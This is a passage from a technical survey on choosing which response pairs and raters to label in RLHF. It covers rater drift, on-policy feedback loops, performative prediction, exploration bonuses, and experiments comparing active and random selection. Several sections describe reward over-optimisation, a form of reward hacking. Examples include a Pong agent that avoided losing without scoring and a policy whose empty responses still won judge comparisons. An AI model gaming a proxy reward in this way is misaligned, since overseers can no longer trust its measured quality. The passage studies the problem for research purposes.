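The learner could gain far more from yes-or-no questions, but a label on them scores about 7,000 times less. About five labels would usually be enough to correct the mistake, because each rater who prefers the shorter response multiplies the odds in favour of 0.1 by nine. An exact Bayesian learner would eventually ask for those labels, but only after becoming equally sure about everything else, which would take nearly 4,000 labels if there were 1,000 other topics like pensions.

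A learner that uses 100 sampled reward functions may never select a pair of answers to a yes-or-no question for labelling. If each sample has a 0.1% chance of favouring shorter answers to these questions, there is a 90% chance that none of them does. Every yes-or-no pair then has an expected loss reduction of exactly zero. Even if a rater labelled one by chance, reweighting the samples couldn't make the learner favour shorter answers, because none of the samples do.

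The most direct check is a random holdout, a set of labels on randomly chosen pairs that the developer uses for neither training nor selection. If 5% of prompts are yes-or-no questions, 400 random labels include about 20 of them. The learner expects the rater to prefer the shorter response in about 2 of the 20, but the rater does so in about 18. The problem is harder to see in the overall error rate, which is 4 percentage points higher than expected, with a standard error of about 2 points, if the learner's estimates are right for all other topics. The developer therefore has to check topics separately, which requires knowing which ones to check.

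Random requests can also correct the mistake. If 1,000 of 10,000 labels go to random pairs, about 50 of those random labels will be on yes-or-no questions. Random requests also give every pair a chance of being selected, which Farquhar and colleagues' weights require. They help less with rare problems, because a type of prompt that makes up one in 10,000 would probably get no random label.

An ensemble can help if its members make different predictions on cases that the labels don't settle. Dasgupta's cautious algorithm similarly requests labels wherever the plausible thresholds give different predictions, instead of relying on the best threshold. But reward models that start from the same language model and train on the same misleading labels can all make the same mistake, in which case the score counts their agreement as certainty.

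### Raters who change their minds

Even a flexible model with a sensible posterior usually assumes that raters' answers come from one fixed reward function plus random noise. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated raters who violate this assumption. For each question, a rater chose between two cases described by 3 to 15 features, such as a patient's years on a waiting list. The learner fitted a linear model to between 5 and 50 answers. The table compares questions chosen by information gain with random questions, using 50 simulated raters per setting.

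| Behaviour of the simulated rater | Accuracy with information gain |
|---|---|
| Random error after weighing the two cases | Higher than random, even with a lot of noise |
| Feature weights vary from one question to the next | About the same at almost every noise level |
| Weights change once, 5 features | Usually recovers and overtakes random |
| Weights change once after 20 or 30 questions, 10 features | Often the same or worse for the rest of the test |
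| Rater uses many features that the learner can't see | Little or no advantage |

The contrast between the first two rows matters for reward models because the Bradley–Terry model assumes noise of the first type. If a rater's weights vary instead, with variance $s^2$ for each feature, the noise in an answer has variance $s^2\lVert d\rVert^2$, where $d$ is the difference between the two cases' features. Pairs with large differences therefore produce the noisiest answers, and information gain in a linear model tends to favour those pairs. This may be why information gain lost its advantage.

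After a labeler changes their mind, their old answers distort both the fitted model and the choice of the next question. Choosing questions at random limits the distortion to the fitted model. Selecting cases near the current decision boundary usually led to slower recovery than selecting by information gain.

Real people change their answers too. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session. On average, the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison.

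Answers were less stable when a fitted model gave the two patients similar scores. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this, but not drift. Models fitted to the same person's answers in different sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. For the least stable people, prediction errors also increased with the number of questions since training, and the increase was clear in three of four tests. A neural Bradley–Terry model trained separately for each person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable people than for the most stable.

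If raters have reconsidered, a developer could give recent labels more weight. If they were tired or distracted, a training method that tolerates noise would be better. Keswani and colleagues found that choices alone don't show which explanation is right for a given person, and suggest asking people for their reasons. Kidney allocation is harder than most comparisons of chatbot responses, so raters may change their answers less often when comparing responses.

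### Choosing the rater as well as the pair

A developer can also choose which rater compares each pair of responses. If the rater has reliability $\beta_j$ and the pair has reward gap $g$, the rater prefers the first response with probability $p = \sigma(\beta_j g)$, and one label provides Fisher information of $\beta_j^2\,p(1-p)$ about the gap.

| Reliability $\beta_j$ | Reward gap of 0 | Reward gap of 3 |
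|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 0.250 | **0.045** |
| 2 | **1.000** | 0.010 |

When two responses are nearly tied, the most reliable rater is by far the most informative. When the gap is 3, that rater almost always picks the better response, so the answer provides little information about the gap's size. The rater with a reliability of 1 makes more mistakes, and their frequency is evidence of how large the gap is.

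A rater's reliability can vary with the type of conversation, so the best rater depends on the pair of outputs being compared. A tax lawyer, for example, may be more reliable than other raters about deductions but not about poems. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu et al., 2024) allows for this variation and uses D-optimal design to choose the conversation and the rater together.

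Choosing raters can help even without choosing pairs. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) draws the pairs at random and selects only the rater. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) compared a learner that chose its rater with one given a random rater in a simulated conference-recommendation task. The learner that chose its rater consistently earned more reward, while the other usually failed to identify the best option.

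These methods must estimate rater reliability, often from the same labels they use to estimate reward. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) warns that partly wrong labels early in training make estimates of rater quality and question value unreliable. If the reward model is confident but wrong, the method could assign low reliability to raters who disagree with the model and then stop asking them for labels.

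Selecting raters can skew the labels even when nobody makes mistakes. Suppose 70% of raters favour detailed answers by a reward gap of 2, and 30% favour brief ones by the same amount. In a random sample of raters, the detailed answer wins 65% of comparisons. A model with one reward function for everyone would fit the majority's preference and assign the minority low reliability. If the program then selects only raters with high estimated reliability, the detailed answer wins 88% of comparisons. Importance weights could recover the 65%, but only if every rater still has some chance of being selected.

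## When the policy being trained produces the outputs to be labelled

So far, we have assumed that the raters' answers don't affect which outputs are waiting to be labelled. In RLHF they often do, because the policy that produces the outputs is trained using those answers. This violates the last premise of the optimality argument, that the candidate pool and the reference sample don't depend on the labels.

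### How one label changes the next question

A label has a chain of effects:

1. The reward model learns from it, so its scores change.
2. Training against the new scores changes the policy.
3. The new policy gives users different responses, and the reward model's errors on those responses become the ones that matter.
4. The new policy also writes the next candidates, so raters can compare different outputs.

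Let $\phi'$ be the reward model after the label, $\pi$ the current policy and $\pi'$ the policy that results from training on $\phi'$. If $\ell(y;\phi')$ is the loss on response $y$, the loss that matters after training is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}[\ell(y;\phi')] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\ell(y;\phi')] \;+\; \Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}[\ell(y;\phi')] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\ell(y;\phi')]\Big).$$

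A score on a fixed sample of the current policy's responses estimates only the first term on the right. It includes the change in the reward model but omits the bracketed term, which is the change in the responses. The fourth effect isn't in the formula because the next candidates matter only for later labels.

### Three responses to one prompt

In an invented example, a policy answers a prompt with response A, B or C. The learner's beliefs about the rewards are normal distributions, and a single rating reveals a response's reward exactly.

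| Response | Probability under the current policy | Expected reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.399 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 0.001 | 1.2 | 2 |

Suppose the loss is the squared error in the estimated reward, averaged over the current policy's responses. Rating A would reduce it by 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.006, and rating C by 0.001 × 2² = 0.004. Expected loss reduction therefore selects A.

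The developer then trains a new policy that always gives the response with the highest estimated reward. The table shows what each rating would achieve on average.

| Rating requested | Squared error, current policy's responses | Squared error, new policy's responses | Expected reward of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 4.0 | 1.20 |
| A | **0.004** | 3.9 | 1.20 |
| C | 0.006 | **0.005** | **1.90** |

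Without a new rating, the new policy always gives C, so the average squared error rises from 0.010 to 4 even though the reward model is unchanged. Rating A would raise the expected reward by only about 0.001, because there is a 2% chance that A turns out to be better than 1.2. Rating C shows whether to give C or fall back on A, which raises the expected reward by about 0.70, to $1 + \mathbb{E}[\max(r_C - 1,\,0)] \approx 1.90$.

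In this case, measuring the error on the new policy's responses is enough to make C the better choice. But that error isn't a safe target in general, because a policy that always gave B would leave no error in the estimated reward, even though B is probably worse than A. The policy-regret score avoids this problem by measuring the reward the new policy earns.

A KL penalty makes the policy change more gradually. Suppose $\tau = 0.5$ and the current probabilities are already the exact solution for the current estimates. Rating C then adds about 0.054 to the penalised objective on average, compared with 0.002 for A.

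If the developer samples 16 responses to the prompt, C is among them only about 1.6% of the time, so the prompt would have to come up about 63 times on average before anyone could rate C. The rating then affects how likely C is to appear again. With $\tau = 0.5$, a rating of 3.2 would raise C's probability to 5.2% and its chance of appearing among the next 16 responses to 57%. A rating of −0.8 would lower that chance to 0.03%. If the low rating was a mistake, raters would almost never get an opportunity to correct it.

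### Over-optimisation

The error jumps from 0.010 to 4 because training moves the policy towards responses that the reward model's training data barely covers. The same movement can cause *reward over-optimisation*, where the reward model's scores keep rising while the true quality of the responses falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from the labels. The researchers then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the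 initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the proxy and the number of labels. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. In the first, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and is back where it started at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

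More labels led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the labels little better than chance.

Ordinary noise doesn't explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of true reward on average. The true reward would therefore rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a different form or that something else is going on. One possibility is that the proxy makes larger errors on responses that were rare when the labels were collected, as with C.

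Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. In their model, the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in expected reward can't exceed

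$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

If $p = 0.01$, the limit from the data is about 3.3σ for 10,000 comparisons and 4.4σ for a million, so a hundred times as many labels raise it by only about a third. The paper recommends letting $K$ grow in line with $\log(pM)$, because a smaller budget wastes information in the labels and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The predicted square-root-of-log relationship fitted experiments with up to 300,000 simulated comparisons, with $R^2$ between 0.97 and 0.99.

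The theorem assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on information about rewards, as when the pool is collected in advance. On-policy collection breaks this assumption, because a policy that has learned from some labels draws its next responses from a better distribution. The theorem's limit may not apply in that case, which is one argument for collecting labels as the policy improves.

### Reward models that change their own data

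*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a forecast that a road will be empty can attract enough drivers to fill it. The theory centres on a *distribution map* $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$, which gives the data distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters $\phi$. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a loop in which the developer optimises the model, deployment shifts the distribution, and the old parameters are then probably no longer optimal.

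Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, apply the theory to reward models. Here $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ consists of prompts with responses from the policy trained on reward model $\phi$. A reward model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that it brings about:

$$\phi_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}(\phi_{\text{PS}})}\big[\ell(x,y;\phi)\big].$$

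A reward model is stable if retraining it on its own policy's responses leaves it unchanged. According to the 2023 survey *Performative Prediction*, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if $\epsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Here $\epsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data to the model's parameters, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ is a limit on how quickly the loss's gradient can change.

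Suppose a reward model has one parameter, a bonus $b$ for longer answers. A larger bonus makes the policy write longer answers, and raters care less about extra length when answers are long. Suppose also that the bonus that best fits the next round of labels is $1 - sb$. With squared-error loss, $\gamma/\beta$ is 1 and the sensitivity is $s$. If $s = 0.5$, the bonus goes from 0 to 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625, and approaches 0.667. With $s = 1.5$, it goes from 0 to 1, −0.5, 1.75 and −1.625, so the policy alternates between padded and very short answers, and the swings keep growing.

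According to Wolf and colleagues, RLHF generally doesn't meet the condition, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy. Retraining may still converge, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Even a stable reward model can leave the policy with high regret. Suppose the reward model wrongly scores C at −5 and the policy always outputs A. The reward model is right about A, so labels on the policy's responses leave it unchanged. The loop has converged, but nobody will find out how good C is because the policy never outputs it for labelling.

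### Mistakes that fresh data can't correct

Banks face a similar problem with loans, because a bank must approve a loan to learn whether the applicant will repay it. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020) study this *one-sided feedback* in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*. They consider a greedy learner that approves every applicant whose predicted outcome is above a cutoff, then refits its model to the outcomes of the approved loans. They prove that this learner may never converge to the best decisions.

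In the proof, one applicant in ten belongs to a group whose features have nothing in common with those of other applicants, so the bank can't learn about this group from data on the others. The group's true average outcome is slightly above the cutoff. For example, suppose the bank starts with 250 random loans, 25 of them to the group, outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and the group's true average is 0.1 above the cutoff. The bank's estimate of that average has a standard error of 0.2, so there is a 31% chance that it falls below the cutoff. If it does, the bank rejects the whole group from then on and never gets the data that would correct the estimate. Its total loss then grows in proportion to the number of applicants.

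The bank would correct an estimate that was too high, because it would continue lending to the group and see the results. On-policy labels have the same asymmetry. The policy gives more of the types of response that a reward model overrates, so raters can mark them down, but it gives fewer of the types that the model underrates, and raters may not see another. Fresh labels are therefore much better at correcting over-optimisation than at finding good responses that the policy has stopped giving.

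Jiang and colleagues solve this by approving an applicant if the prediction plus a margin for uncertainty exceeds the cutoff. The margin is larger for applicants who are unlike those the bank has already approved. The total loss then grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round approaches zero. They compared seven methods on ten datasets with two cutoffs each, and theirs had the lowest loss in 18 of the 20 tests with linear regression and 15 of the 20 with logistic regression. In one linear-regression test, on predicting which bank customers would subscribe to a product, its loss was 75, compared with 164 for the greedy learner.

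### Refreshing the sample

The simplest response to a changing policy is to keep drawing new reference samples and candidate pools from it. Wolf and colleagues tested the effect of fresh data over four rounds of RLHF, without active selection. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled them. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million.

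Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but the gains levelled off after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, whereas in the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergences. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones, so old labels remained useful after the policy had changed.

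Restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model in every round was safest. When training instead continued from the previous round's policy, a policy that had over-optimised early didn't recover, partly because its responses had become less varied. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly warns that reward-model errors can build up and become hard to correct once the policy stops generating diverse alternatives.

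The reward model can also adapt between rounds of labelling. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that takes a reward model trained on older comparisons and repeatedly adjusts it to the current policy's responses. With this method, PPO training progressed faster and the policy did better on a separate evaluation set.

A refreshed sample still represents the policy before the next label. A developer could estimate what the policy will do afterwards by reweighting the sample, without training a new policy for each possible answer. If an answer would change the mean reward of response $y$ from $\bar r(y)$ to $\bar r'(y)$, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective implies a weight proportional to

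$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\bar r'(y)-\bar r(y)}{\tau}\right).$$

This takes little compute, but it works only for responses in the sample. If C isn't there, reweighting can't show that it matters.

### Optimistic exploration

*Optimistic exploration* makes uncertain responses more common by adding a bonus for uncertainty to their estimated rewards. If the developer in the three-response example uses $\tau = 0.5$ and a bonus of one standard deviation, the probability of C rises from 0.1% to 4.6%, and its chance of appearing among 16 responses rises from 1.6% to 53%. However, the policy that collects the data sometimes gives responses that turn out to be bad.

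The bonus helps only if the resulting comparisons are informative. VPO was already optimistic, yet it could spend thousands of rounds comparing two bad responses. Li and Yan show that comparing each new response with one from a fixed reference policy doesn't always fix this. In their second example, the reference policy nearly always gives a very bad response. Almost anything beats it, so the raters' choices don't show which of two much better responses is best. If the reference policy gives each of those two with probability $1/\kappa$, there is at least a 1 in 64 chance that the regret per round stays at 0.01 or more for the smaller of $\kappa$ and $e^{r_{\max}}/2$ rounds.

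Comparing successive policies, as their own method does, raises the standard of comparison as the policy improves. Under an assumption about how well the reference policy matches human preferences, the method's total regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than

$$T^{(\tau+1)/(\tau+2)},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and constants. When $\tau$ is close to zero, a hundred times as many rounds lead to about 10 times as much regret. When $\tau = 1$, they lead to about 22 times as much. Earlier optimistic methods had bounds that grow with $\sqrt{T}$, which is at least as slow, but multiplied by a factor that is exponential in $r_{\max}/\tau$. Li and Yan's bound has no such factor. It covers only a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, so it doesn't address how labels on one prompt help with another.

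Other researchers argue that RLHF may not need a bonus. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method that fits a reward model, calculates the best KL-penalised policy for it, and compares one response from that policy with one from the reference policy. The paper proves that the method's regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalised policy gives every response at least $e^{-1/\tau}$ times its probability under the reference policy, so no type of response can disappear completely, whereas loans to the rejected group could.

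But that minimum can be very small. It falls from about 1/7 of the original probability when $\tau = 0.5$ to 1/22,000 when $\tau = 0.1$. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) compares the guarantees for the greedy and optimistic methods. Apart from shared factors, the greedy bound is proportional to $e^{2/\tau}\log T$ and the optimistic bound to the *eluder dimension* $d$, which measures how long new observations can keep revealing large disagreements among reward functions that fitted the earlier data.

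With 50,000 rounds, the greedy method has the better guarantee at $\tau = 0.5$ if $d$ is above about 590. At $\tau = 0.1$, $d$ would have to be above 5 billion. These figures ignore constants, and a method with a weak guarantee can still perform well. But a simulation with three prompts and three responses showed the same pattern. The greedy method had much lower regret when the penalty was strong or moderate, and the optimistic method overtook it as the penalty became weaker.

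The KL penalty used in training can be weak. Li and Yan cite values of about 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, which make the greedy guarantee far too loose to be useful. Developers can also keep the policy close to its starting point by stopping training early, which Gao and colleagues found had much the same effect on the gold score as a KL penalty. None of the greedy proofs covers early stopping, so it is unclear how much ordinary RLHF explores without an added exploration method.

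### Efficient Exploration at Scale

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested frequent updates and active selection together on the language model Gemma 9B, which they trained on 200,000 varied prompts. A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulated the raters. Every prompt got one comparison, and the prompts came in batches of 64. The researchers compared four algorithms.

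| Algorithm | Policy that writes the responses | Choice of pair | Model updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Initial policy | Random | After all labels |
| Periodic RLHF | Policy from the last retraining | Random | Full retraining every 400 batches |
| Online RLHF | Current policy | Random, from 16 responses | After every batch |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | Highest choice variance, from 16 responses | After every batch |

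Choice variance is the ensemble's disagreement about which response a rater would prefer. The ensemble consists of 100 small networks on top of the shared language model, and they add less than 5% to the number of parameters. For a prompt asking whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

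Updating the policy after every batch can make training unstable. In earlier online methods, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant, which they call an *affirmative nudge*, to the training signal for each response. Without it, they had to lower the learning rate or go back to an earlier version of the policy, and both gave worse results.

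The researchers measured performance by how often the simulated rater would prefer the trained policy's response to the initial policy's on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration did as well as offline RLHF with 200,000. Selection accounts for only part of this more than tenfold saving, because they report large gains both from the step from offline to online RLHF and from the step from online RLHF to information-directed exploration. The first step changes where the responses come from and how often the models learn, but raters still see random pairs. The second step isolates the effect of selection fairly well. It also gives the reward model a larger output network, but the researchers found that this network didn't improve the other algorithms.

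The paper also projects a 1,000-fold saving, with a million labels matching a billion offline ones. This is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to the win rates $w$ after $n$ labels, separately for each algorithm, and extended both curves. The largest offline run had 200,000 labels, so the projection extends that curve by a factor of 5,000. It is also very sensitive to the exponents. A saving that grows from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million implies that $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

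The simulated rater makes the task easier in some respects, because its choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with one fixed reward function, whereas real raters have different tastes and sometimes change their minds. The same simulator was also used to evaluate the final policies, so the results measure how well those policies learned the simulator's preferences.

Choice variance has no reference sample, so in a fixed pool it could waste labels on irrelevant outputs. Here the candidates are the current policy's responses to the kind of prompts it has to answer, so they are already fairly relevant. This may help explain why such a simple score worked well. Asghari and colleagues left the choice of prompts to future work.

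The score also can't select a response that the policy doesn't produce. If C were among the 16 responses, choice variance would almost certainly include it in the pair, but in the example it is missing about 98% of the time. The uncertainty estimates affect which responses go to the rater, but they don't reward the policy for writing uncertain ones. When collecting responses, the system samples each token from only the five most likely ones, so it can never produce a response that needs a less likely token, even a good one.

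## What experiments show against random selection

In Asghari and colleagues' experiments, choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement required many fewer labels than choosing them at random. Researchers have tested similar rules since 2017, but several found little or no benefit.

### Robots, games and summaries

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari game players from comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept the pairs on which the predictions of three reward models varied most. To test this selection method, they repeated the training with random pairs, using a program in place of human raters. They used 700 labels for the robots and 5,500 for the game players.

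Christiano and colleagues found that on some tasks, their selection rule led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random. They called the rule a crude approximation and wrote that it would be ideal to select by the expected value of information, which they left to future work. When they collected every label at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on forever.

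In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) count a benefit from Christiano and colleagues' rule in about three quarters of those tasks. They tried the same idea on language, with a 417-million-parameter reward model and a pool of about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. For each label, they drew 16 comparisons at random and picked one by total uncertainty, ensemble variance or Thompson sampling, which chooses a random member of the ensemble and takes the item with the highest reward from that member. After 4,096 labels and five runs per method, none of the three was significantly better than random selection.

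No method had much room to outperform the others in this experiment. Even with all 93,000 labels, the same model agreed with raters only 62% of the time, give or take 3 points, compared with 50% for guessing.

Gleave and Irving also checked whether the uncertainty estimates were the problem. They trained one reward model on all the human labels and used its predictions to label data for new ensembles, so they knew the true probability of every choice. The rank correlation between an ensemble's variance and its actual error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, variance explained only 13% of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

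### Choosing among responses from 30 models

Melikidze and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing two responses per prompt from those written by 30 language models, which came from 12 families and varied widely in size. An AI judge scored each chosen response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the response with the higher average was marked as preferred. The main experiment used about 60,000 prompts. The researchers then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset, once as a reward model and once as a policy, using DPO.

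Three of the rules come from research on *dueling bandits*, a problem in which a learner repeatedly compares two options. Two others, DRTS and DeltaUCB, are new and are designed to find pairs with a large gap in quality. The table gives each dataset's gain over the untrained starting model. The policy column is the average over four benchmarks, and the reward-model column is the score on RewardBench 2.

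| Rule | Pair it selects | Responses judged per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random responses, and one of the other three | 4 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | Responses from a large and a small Qwen model | 0 | **0.137** | 0.100 |
| InfoMax (dueling bandit) | Widest margin of error on who wins | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
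| DTS (dueling bandit) | Best response under each of two posterior samples | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB (dueling bandit) | Safest winner and its strongest rival | 2 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | Best response under one posterior sample, worst under another | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest gap that is still plausible | 2 | 0.120 | **0.339** |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise. By that standard, all three dueling-bandit rules produced worse policies than random selection. DTS and MaxMinLCB found good responses, but both responses in a pair tended to be good. DPO makes the policy more likely to give the winner and less likely to give the loser, so training on such a pair also makes the policy less likely to give a good response.

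InfoMax is the closest of the nine to the disagreement score that worked so well for Asghari and colleagues. Its reward model outperformed the one from random selection by 0.019, which is just within the noise, but its policy was clearly worse.

DRTS and DeltaUCB were the best active selection rules for training policies. Policies trained with these rules on 5,000 to 10,000 labels did better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match reward models trained on a full dataset collected without active selection.

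These gains are hard to explain by what the labels reveal about preferences. DeltaUCB selects the pair with the largest value of

$$\hat r(y_1) - \hat r(y_2) + \beta(s_1 + s_2),$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the two estimated rewards and $\beta$ sets the weight of uncertainty. It therefore favours pairs whose winner the learner can often predict. If the learner is 95% sure of the winner, the label provides at most 0.29 bits. The rule from *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* does the opposite and subtracts the estimated gap from the margin of error.

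DeltaQwen uses no labels. It treats the 32-billion-parameter model's response as better than the 0.6-billion-parameter model's. It still produced the best policy, so that improvement must come from the text of the responses. A developer building a DPO dataset is therefore partly choosing examples for the model to imitate and avoid, as well as choosing which labels would be most informative.

DeltaQwen produced by far the worst reward models. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. The reward model could also have learned to recognise which of the two Qwen models wrote a response, which doesn't help it judge responses from other models. DeltaQwen's policies also did much worse when the researchers replaced DPO with two related algorithms, IPO and SimPO. Random selection did remarkably well with those algorithms, but only with large datasets. DRTS and DeltaUCB remained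 among the best and needed fewer labels.

### Choosing among the policy's own responses

A pool of responses from 30 models contains many bad ones to contrast with the good ones. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead describes experiments that drew every candidate from the policy in training. The experiments trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters using online DPO, which keeps collecting comparisons as the policy changes.

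The active method, APL, first keeps the prompts for which the policy's responses have the highest entropy. From those, it selects the response pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. The gap measures how differently training has changed the probabilities of the two responses. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference policy, so every gap is zero and the second step cannot rank the pairs.

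The researchers used several AI judges so that the result wouldn't depend on any one of them. DeBERTa is a weak reward model, Skywork is a strong one, and Beaver specialises in safety. They also used three sizes of GPT-5. The win rate in the table is how often the judge preferred the trained policy to the model before DPO. The last two columns give the change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, in percentage points. All figures are means and standard deviations over three runs.

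| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, APL | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 0.55 ± 0.20 | 0.76 ± 0.20 | −9.6 ± 15.9 | +0.1 ± 0.4 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 0.79 ± 0.32 | 0.97 ± 0.00 | −12.4 ± 14.1 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.85 ± 0.01 | 0.66 ± 0.01 | +0.5 ± 0.3 | +0.7 ± 0.2 |
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 ± 0.00 | 0.49 ± 0.01 | +0.1 ± 0.1 | +0.1 ± 0.0 |
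| Instructions, Skywork, Gemma-2B | 0.53 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.11 | −9.6 ± 17.1 | −9.4 ± 16.8 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 0.44 ± 0.34 | +1.1 ± 0.6 | −9.4 ± 18.9 |

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including every combination that used a GPT-5 judge.

Oh and colleagues see one possible use for APL, which is to prevent collapses such as those of Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task, but the evidence for this is thin. With Beaver as the judge, the figures for random selection are consistent with one run losing about 28 points of accuracy and the other two losing almost nothing, so the contrast with APL may rest on a single run. On instruction following, APL did not prevent Gemma-2B's collapse under Skywork, and Llama-3.2-3B collapsed under DeBERTa with APL but not with random selection. Average accuracy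 fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and in three with APL.

The win rates are sometimes meaningless. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 0.70.

APL also took 20.2 times as long per cycle of labelling and training, 181 seconds compared with 9. Oh and colleagues consider this hard to justify, but whether it is justified depends on what labels cost. If a cycle labels 64 pairs, the batch size in their training, and a GPU costs four dollars an hour, the extra time costs about 19 cents. Saving one label per cycle would more than cover that if human labels cost a dollar each, but APL would have to save about 19 of the 64 if AI labels cost a cent each.

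### Positive results and their baselines

A selection method can also look good because the random baseline is weak, for example if only the active method gets fresh responses from the current policy. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem. In every round, the current policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the active method selected 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs to label. Random selection used the same kind of pool and the same training procedure.

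Their method scores a pair by

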